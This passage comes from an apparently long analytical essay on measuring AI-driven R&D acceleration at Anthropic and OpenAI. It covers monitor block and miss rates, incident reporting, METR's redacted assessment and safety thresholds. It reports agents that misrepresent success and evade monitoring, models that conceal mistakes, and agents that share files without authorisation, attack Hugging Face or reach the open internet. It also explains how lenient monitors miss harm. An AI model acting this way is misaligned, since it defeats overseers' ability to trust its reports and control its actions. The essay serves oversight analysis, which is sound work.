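The two monitors' rates are hard to compare. Infobae reports that the offline monitor flags one or two cases per 1,000. If each case is a transcript, 100,000 flags a week implies 50 to 100 million transcripts. The platform's weekly decisions would then average only two to five per transcript, which seems too few for agents that work for hours. The offline monitor may also cover other activity, or it may split long sessions into many transcripts.

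In June, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarised an analysis by the University of Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI, based on what labs had disclosed. The analysis found that Anthropic and OpenAI both checked their internal coding agents only after a session had ended. OpenAI's checks covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At the average pace in the table, an agent makes more than 20 decisions in that time, and the lab may already have merged the agent's code. Screening actions before agents take them is therefore a substantial improvement, provided that the monitor detects the harmful ones.

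### What a low block rate can mean

A monitor blocks harmful actions, but also some harmless ones by mistake. A low number of blocks might mean that agents behave well, that the monitor is lenient, or that it misses harmful actions. If three labs each screened a billion decisions and blocked 21,000 of them, close to Anthropic's rate, a different one of these explanations could apply to each lab.

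| Lab | Harmful actions attempted | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved agents | 10,500 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 500 |
| Lenient monitor | 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 180,000 |
| Monitor that can't recognise harm | 50,000 | 0 | 21,000 | 50,000 |

All three labs could publish the same block rate, but their miss rates (the share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through) are about 5% in the first lab, 90% in the second and 100% in the third. Anthropic's published August figures do not appear to include a miss rate.

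Labs have practical reasons to make a monitor lenient. A monitor that wrongly blocked one harmless action in 1,000 would interrupt Anthropic's agents a million times a month, or about once a day for each running agent. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, companies tend to trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. This saves time, but a rule against a rare and serious event may go unused for years before it is needed.

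A change in the block rate over time is also ambiguous. When a lab introduces a new model, the monitor's rules are still based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them, according to Help Net Security. A fall in blocks after a launch could mean that the new model behaves better or that it misbehaves in ways the rules don't cover. If the block rate and the miss rate stay constant while the number of decisions doubles, twice as many harmful actions get through.

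A lack of alarms may even mean that no monitor was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's misuse classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. These classifiers check conversations and are separate from the agent monitors, but anyone who looked only at the number of flags from those platforms would have seen no sign of misuse.

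Rates from different studies may use different units. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Each figure is about a thousand times Anthropic's block rate, but Anthropic's rate is per decision, and a session contains many decisions. If sessions averaged 1,000 decisions and each bad session contained one bad decision, 2% of sessions would equal one bad decision in 50,000, almost the same as Anthropic's rate. The two measures also cover different behaviour. When an agent falsely reports success, there may be no single action for a monitor to block.

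### How to read the number of cases that people see

The number of cases passed to people, about 50 a week, could also depend on the agents' behaviour or the lab's capacity. If the automated review passes on every case above a fixed level of seriousness, a rise to 100 would suggest that agents were behaving worse, that there were more of them, or that detection had improved. If it ranks the cases and staff read the top 50, the number would stay at 50 however badly the agents behaved. Mint's phrase "highest-priority cases" suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the review ranks them.

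Reading a fixed number of cases each week becomes less adequate as agents do more work. If 40 serious cases occur each week and the automated review ranks them all at the top, reading 50 is enough. If agents do three times as much work and behave no worse, there will be 120 serious cases a week, and people will miss at least 70 of them. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis put Anthropic's human review at roughly 30 summaries a week. The August figure may reflect a modest increase in capacity, though a summary and a case may differ.

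Adding reviewers helps only if they can find the serious cases. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares the problem to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false alarms. It cites a burnout rate of 71% among professionals in security operations centres.

The reviewers also need independent evidence. Help Net Security describes how agents submit code for review with their own account of what they did and why, and reviewers tend to accept the stated intent. Agents' mistakes can also become part of the standard reviewers use, because people and later agents come to treat the accumulating agent-written code and tests as normal, including any blind spots.

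### How to estimate the miss rate

The most direct way to estimate the miss rate is to stage harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches. Chan and colleagues include this in their list of metrics as oversight red-teaming. If a monitor caught 285 of 300 staged actions, the estimated miss rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%. Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, that outsiders would need a published detection rate for known misbehaviour and red-teaming by independent third parties to check Anthropic's supervision figures.

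Staged tests can include only misbehaviour that their writers have thought of. A capable model trying to avoid detection might also misbehave in ways the tests don't include. The measured miss rate would therefore probably be too low for the cases that matter most. It would still be much more informative than the block rate, and a lab could repeat the same tests whenever it changed the monitor or the model.

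Checking a random sample of actions that the monitor allowed would avoid this weakness, but it is inefficient when harmful actions are rare. If one allowed action in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any.

A lab can also search old transcripts with a better or more sensitive monitor. Anything serious the search finds is a known miss by the original monitor. Anthropic ran such a search in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reports that the company flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for closer review, then used its own models and interpretability tools to work out what had happened. That rate is roughly ten to twenty times the one Infobae gives for the offline monitor. The two searches may have covered different activity, but the contrast illustrates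 how much the number of flags depends on the threshold a lab chooses.

The search also showed how late detection can be, because it found an incident from January only in August. Whatever monitoring Anthropic had in January either did not cover that activity or did not detect the problem. A search like this gives only a lower limit on the number of missed incidents, since the second monitor can miss some too. It also depends on the lab keeping complete records.

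Outsiders have had little chance to test any of this. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's report, so the reviewers could not check the monitors against the underlying records. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators who would have access to those records, and it wants them to monitor these figures and report incidents.

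### Incident reports as a second record

Unlike monitoring figures, which describe routine activity, incident reports describe particular cases in which something went wrong. On 16 September 2026, the day before Anthropic published its measurements, OpenAI announced that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with the first six reports. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, these included cases of models concealing mistakes and of agents sharing files without authorisation.

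Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible incident. The company's safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, but set no deadline for complex ones. OpenAI told Reuters that the July attack on Hugging Face would have counted as complex, so the most serious incidents may take the longest to be published.

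The number of published incidents depends on how many occur, how many the lab notices, and how many it decides to publish. If OpenAI published twelve reports in the next six months instead of six, its models might be behaving worse, or its staff might be looking harder or publishing a broader range of incidents. OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

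Late discovery also distorts the trend. Suppose two incidents happen every month, and a lab discovers one immediately and the other seven months later. A chart of known incidents will always show a fall over the latest seven months, even though the rate of incidents hasn't changed. This concern is realistic, since one of OpenAI's six reports concerned a test in October 2025, eleven months before publication. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

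Outsiders sometimes find incidents that a lab has not disclosed. The Next Web reports that researchers identified at least ten undisclosed sites that OpenAI's agents had used. That same week, OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns*, OpenAI promised its reporting framework after journalists revealed further misbehaviour by its agents. A lab's own list of incidents is therefore likely to be incomplete, because the lab may not know about an incident or may choose not to publish it.

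The break-ins of 2026 also show the limits of monitoring one platform. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not during routine work. Anthropic's claim to screen 100% of actions applies to its most-used internal platform, but agents can also run in tests, in training and on other internal systems. If such a platform had 80% of a lab's agent activity and nobody monitored the rest, the lab could truthfully report screening 100% of actions on the platform while screening only 80% overall. The remaining 20% might carry more of the risk, because labs deliberately give models dangerous tasks in security tests and often test new models before knowing how they behave.

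Incident reports would be more useful as an indicator if each one stated where the agent was running, when the incident happened, and who discovered it. Readers could then see whether monitors were finding a larger share of incidents, and finding them sooner. They could also estimate how many remained undiscovered, with a method ecologists use to count animals. For example, if a lab's monitors found 20 incidents, outside researchers independently found 10, and 4 were on both lists, the monitors caught 40% of the incidents the outsiders found. If the monitors' 20 were also 40% of all incidents, the total would be about 50, and 24 of them would be on neither list. The true total would probably be higher, because both groups are more likely to find the conspicuous incidents.

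## An outside assessment with inside access: METR at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they examined many of the records behind the company's figures, and published their assessment on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had persuaded them, so readers can check only part of the argument.

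### What METR examined, and on what terms

METR wanted to know whether growth in Anthropic's capabilities had sped up, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It also looked for bottlenecks that might prevent further acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, which over eleven weeks is roughly half a year of one person's work. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied many kinds of internal data, which Mowshowitz lists in METR's words. The table groups the main kinds by the question each could help answer.

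| Records METR saw | What they could help establish |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers | Whether capabilities were growing faster |
| Training compute in each area | Whether bigger training runs explained the growth |
| Past efficiency gains in pretraining, reinforcement learning, data use and inference | Whether better methods explained it |
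| Headcount, and which employees were behind which advances | Whether hiring explained it |
| Code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys by team | How heavily research relied on AI |
| Documents on autonomous research contributions | Whether AI was advancing research by itself |

METR and Anthropic agreed in advance to leave particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR believes these two know as much about measuring R&D acceleration as anyone at the company. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but it also means that employees of the company under review shaped some of the evidence.

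METR never tried the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultancy's website, reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for the models that matter most to its estimate.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Donations fund METR, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticises the redactions. It therefore still depends on these companies, even without being paid by them.

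Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion about this, so Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety remains unverified.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text without METR's consent. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the public version is that report after the cuts.

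### How much faster

The public case rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

METR based its overall conclusion partly on the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that, for well-specified tasks, Anthropic's pace of improvement by October 2026 was roughly double what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

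| Estimate | Acceleration factor | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | Everything METR saw, weighed subjectively |
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions, including how task difficulty is distributed |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 | – |
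| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | – |

The benchmark result is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. According to Brinsa, the interval leaves out uncertainty about which models belong in the trend. It also depends on one assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. This matters because solving a few more of the hardest tasks counts as a bigger advance if those tasks lie further apart on the scale. Other assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so someone with only the AECI scores could reasonably doubt that progress had sped up.

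Adding other developers' models reduces the factor to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, part of the measured acceleration would not be real. The earlier pace would have to be about 36% higher than the pace calculated from Anthropic's scores for the factor to fall from 1.9 to 1.4. If the second is right, Anthropic's own series might be the better measure of the acceleration.

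METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company recovering from a weak period can double its pace by doing only what its competitors have already done. OpenAI's progress gives this some support, because its frontier has risen only slightly faster since August 2025 than Epoch's trend for the whole field.

### What the unreleased models add

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

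The released models had left open whether Anthropic's scores showed a one-time jump at Mythos Preview or a lasting acceleration. In early September, Anthropic still thought a one-time jump fitted better. Brinsa reports that these newer models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible.

Most of the acceleration came too early for the unreleased models to have caused it, although The Indian Express describes them as the cause. The faster trend dates from October 2025, and a model that finished training a year later could not have contributed to work done the previous winter. METR treats these models mainly as evidence that progress sped up. They may also have helped with the most recent work, and the effect of that help would show up in their successors.

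An unreleased model has no release date, so METR used the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it. A trend that mixes the two kinds of date can mislead. Suppose a lab's models improve by 20 points in twelve months, and the lab always releases them two months after its staff get access. If an analyst dates the older model by release and the newer one by internal access, the improvement appears to take ten months, and the trend looks 20% too steep. Dating every model by internal access avoids this error.

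The AECI also covers only some of what models do. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani explain that METR's estimate applies to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Progress may have been slower on "messy" work, where success is hard to define. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for its best models.

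METR could instead have underestimated the acceleration, for reasons included in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text. Some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, and further automation could raise them more. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects outside the lab.

### How METR divided the credit

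A lab's progress can speed up because its training compute grows faster, or because it hires more people, has better ideas or uses more AI. METR is confident in ruling out only the first. Anthropic's training runs kept getting larger, but steady growth in compute was already part of the earlier trend. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster, and METR found that it had not.

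That finding alone doesn't rule out compute for experiments as an explanation. If experiments received a growing share of Anthropic's fast-rising R&D spending, researchers could have tested more ideas even without better AI. The figures in Anthropic's prospectus don't show whether this happened, because they don't separate spending on experiments from other R&D spending.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's part grew afterwards. By October 2026, its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the causes, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

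Another researcher said that before AI could help, implementing an idea took a day or two, so people skipped many experiments that they now run. This fits METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Staff reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although they saw "signs of life".

Even with perfect data, the 80% would depend on how METR divided the credit, because the speedups from different causes multiply. Suppose that hiring alone would make progress 1.2 times as fast and AI alone would make it 1.67 times as fast, so that together they double it. Removing AI then lowers the pace from 2 to 1.2, which eliminates 80% of the increase. An equally correct calculation adds AI first, which raises the pace from 1 to 1.67, accounting for 67% of the increase.

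### What a doubling would require of researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra assumes that capability depends on training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", the improvements in methods that get more out of the same chips. Since training compute kept growing at its old rate, the multipliers must account for the whole acceleration. To double the overall pace, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds of progress before, or three times as fast if they supplied half. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

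Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4x to 9x. She then raises her estimate to about 10x because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Keeping up the new pace therefore requires more and more uplift, and by October Anthropic had been accelerating for months.

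Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x in the staff polls. The agreement may be a coincidence, given how little effort staff put into their answers and how uncertain her own figure is. Her result also depends on METR's central estimate of 2x. The table repeats her first two steps across METR's range, giving AI 80% of the credit and assuming better methods supplied two thirds of earlier progress.

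| Overall pace compared with before | Pace with only AI's contribution | Speed-up in finding better methods | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.4x | 1.8x |
| 2x | 1.8x | 2.2x | 4.8x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 3.4x | 11.6x |

The bottom row is close to the staff's estimate of 12x, and the top row is close to the 1.55x that Greenblatt guessed for an earlier model. METR would not be surprised by either overall pace, so its estimate does little to narrow down how much more productive AI has made Anthropic's researchers.

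### Whether anything will slow it down

METR looked for limits in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and no strongly diminishing returns. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

METR is not confident in this part of the assessment. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so more information might have changed it again. Readers can't judge how close any limit is, because Anthropic removed the details along with its forecasts for future models.

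The absence of a bottleneck is also better evidence that progress will continue than that it will keep speeding up. According to Cotra, uplift from AI has to grow just to hold the pace of progress at twice the old rate. A lab whose uplift grew only that fast would show no bottleneck and no further acceleration. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement. Both conclusions depend on the part of METR's assessment in which METR has little confidence.

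If the central estimate is right, it bears on the older dispute about compute. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour alone could never double research effort. But the middle row of the table above requires methods to improve at 2.2 times the earlier rate. If methods improve in proportion to research effort, Anthropic's research would have to depend less on compute than in that example. An overall pace of 1.3x would be compatible with the example, and so would a higher pace if experiment compute had also grown faster than usual.

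METR had not expected to find a doubling. It thinks diminishing returns and the dependence on compute make a large acceleration unlikely unless some other input grows remarkably. Most of the team had changed their minds by the end, though significant disagreement remained. Mowshowitz was surprised by their reaction, because the labs had been warning about fast progress for months. But the full evidence is probably stronger than the public part alone, since it persuaded sceptical evaluators, and outsiders can observe little else about it.

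### The argument over the redactions

According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could not describe some of the cuts clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. It did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it into one picture. Publishing it would not have settled every question, but it would have let other researchers try their own interpretations. METR thinks the public now relies on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

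McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, though the company is still weighing the pros and cons. He also stressed that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions match his own.

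His argument is strongest for details of method. If a particular training technique had produced most of the gain, publishing it would help every competitor. The argument is weaker for summary figures, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, which show that faster progress is possible but not how to achieve it. Even those figures could help a competitor decide where to invest. McCandlish also cited commercial sensitivity, which would justify the same cuts even if there were no danger. Outsiders therefore can't tell which reason led to any particular redaction.

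Brinsa objects that although METR controlled the conclusions, Anthropic controlled the evidence. He is also concerned about the delay before the public learns of an internal advance. If a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen during that delay or not at all. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a heavily redacted report to none. He also supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

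Disclosure to Congress or a regulator would address much of McCandlish's concern if the recipient kept the material confidential. It would not give competitors a roadmap, and it would let someone other than METR check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In March, Chan and colleagues proposed such confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Both "roughly two" and "less than two" are accurate for that figure, but METR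 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR reviewed that risk report with the same access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What readers can check for themselves

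Outsiders can partly check the AECI estimate using Anthropic's system cards, which give scores and margins of error for released models, although most of the underlying tests are private. The scores in the 1 September card show little sign that the pace has doubled, since Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 by less than even the old rate would predict. Two models are too few to refute METR's estimate, but they show how much it depends on models that outsiders cannot test.

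Readers have to take the 80% attribution and the assessment of bottlenecks almost entirely on trust. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR has rejected Anthropic's arguments before. On the February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion of very low risk if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. That is some reason to trust METR's independence, though independent evaluators can still misread ambiguous data.

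Later releases will provide a better test. If the old trend was about 15 points a year, Anthropic's best model would be 13.5 points above that trend after one year at 1.9 times the old pace, 6 points above at 1.4 times, and 1.5 points above at 1.1 times. Recent scores have margins of error of about four points downwards and up to seven upwards, so one new model's score could probably distinguish the highest of these paces from the lowest but might not distinguish 1.9 from 1.4. Outside researchers could then repeat the comparison on public benchmarks. Anthropic doesn't plan to release all the models METR studied, so these researchers may have to wait for their successors.

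McCandlish also promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed of progress. The report would be most useful as a check if it included figures that Anthropic had removed from METR's version.

### Assessments of other labs

METR's finding applies to one company. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each developer and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. In May 2026, METR published a Frontier Risk Report covering February and March, and in August it published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

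METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks inside OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, they found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. The exercise tested how well OpenAI supervises its agents, not how fast its research is moving.

Assessing research speed at OpenAI with the same method would help explain the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic alone and 1.4 with all developers included. If OpenAI had also doubled its pace since late 2025, a slow period at Anthropic would be a much less likely explanation. The public version of the assessment might also contain more evidence, because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has already published the prediction loss for several generations of its models.

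## Thresholds, verification and gaming

A doubling of pace is also the point at which Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions, so METR's estimate bears on whether the company is supposed to strengthen them.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of safety rules whose current version took effect in July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the policy's threshold for automated R&D. One is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which capabilities improve, which Anthropic defines as two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling. The company distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which by Greenblatt's formula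 would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

A doubling counts only if it meets several conditions. The table compares them with METR's findings.

| Condition in the policy | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR |
| Twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help | METR compared the pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, not its fastest stretch |
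| Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part | METR's best guess is 80% of the acceleration |
| Continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration | No significant bottleneck in sight, but METR has little confidence in this |

The second condition could change the answer. Suppose Anthropic's models gained an average of 15 points a year before October 2025, and 18 points in their best year. A current pace of 28.5 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the best year.

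### What follows from crossing it

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, recording critical development activity and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal tests that find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. An outsider could check the last of these by counting the ways found, but would find it much harder to judge whether the security research is "ambitious".

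Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter policy, pledging to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts how a new version of the policy replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps. Anthropic describes what is in these roadmaps as public goals that it will grade itself on, rather than hard commitments. Kaplan said the company made the change because unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Tech Trenches, a critic of the company, accepts this reasoning and is worried by it, because any promise that puts a company at a disadvantage could fail in the same way.

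The threshold has also changed. In March 2025, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that Anthropic would add security protections if a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job or speed up scaling too much. The current policy sets a much higher threshold for automation, requiring a model to be able to do the work of the whole research staff rather than one junior member. But the doubling test covers the case where progress speeds up substantially before AI can do the whole job, which METR had criticised the February risk report for missing.

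Companies can also drop a commitment as it comes due. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before it trained a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released such a model without publishing detailed tests for those signs. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy and that the current one defined the fourth level's capability thresholds.

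Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends frequent revision of these policies. He regards them as first attempts, which companies should try out and correct, and thinks critics should watch how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. That is reasonable for a young field. But a revision made just as a company reaches a threshold is hard to judge, because outsiders could not tell whether the company had learned something or found the old policy inconvenient. Anthropic is in that position now. It is considering changes to its policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

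### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, warned of a model that improves itself and so gets better at making further improvements, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI may have revised since, defines two levels of self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI R&D. Evidence of this could be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would have to sustain that speed for several months.

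OpenAI requires stronger security at its High threshold. At Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This strictest requirement starts at about five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's much milder one starts at twice its baseline.

The High level has the same weakness as staff surveys, because someone has to imagine how the researchers would work with a human assistant instead. OpenAI's announcement of an automated research intern doesn't settle whether the level has been reached. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but by October each researcher had several agents working at once, and the definition doesn't specify how many interns equal one engineer.

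### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

The August 2026 risk report shows that a precise threshold helps little when the measurement is imprecise. Anthropic publicly concluded that the models it had by 15 July were below the threshold, with a less than twofold speed-up. Webull reports that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

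METR, which calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. But according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up.

An estimate of 1.97 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. If it had the same relative uncertainty as METR's main benchmark estimate (1.5 to 2.8), the chance that the true factor exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic would have needed an estimate of about 1.5 to be 95% sure that the factor was below 2. When precautions start therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. They start at an estimate of about 1.5 if the trigger is that a lab can no longer rule out a doubling, and at about 2.6 if the lab must be able to demonstrate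 a doubling with the same confidence.

Confirming that a lab has sped up also takes time. Suppose a lab's pace suddenly doubles from 15 to 30 index points a year. Its models' scores will take about three months to rise 4 points above the old trend, which is roughly the downward margin of error on Anthropic's recent scores. By then the lab will have made as much progress as it would have made in more than six months at the old rate.

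### Anthropic's answer in November

Anthropic warned investors in its 26 October prospectus that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Four days later, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, judging by METR's report and the wording of the policy.

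Anthropic agreed on 10 November, in a second amendment to the prospectus, that it had met the threshold, but on different grounds. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

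Acting on expectations avoids waiting for benchmark results, but it makes the decision almost impossible for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its forecasts are among the evidence it removed from METR's report. If the acceleration failed to appear, the company would have to decide whether the threshold still counted as met.

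Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors learned of it through a securities filing. McCandlish had promised, in the post ETV Bharat reproduces, that the company's report on its speed of progress would cover where it stood against the policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking. Anthropic repeated in the Mythos 5.2 card that it would soon publish more about acceleration, and wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. The most useful things the report could contain are the forecasts and the date by which each precaution will be in place.

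### When a measure becomes a target

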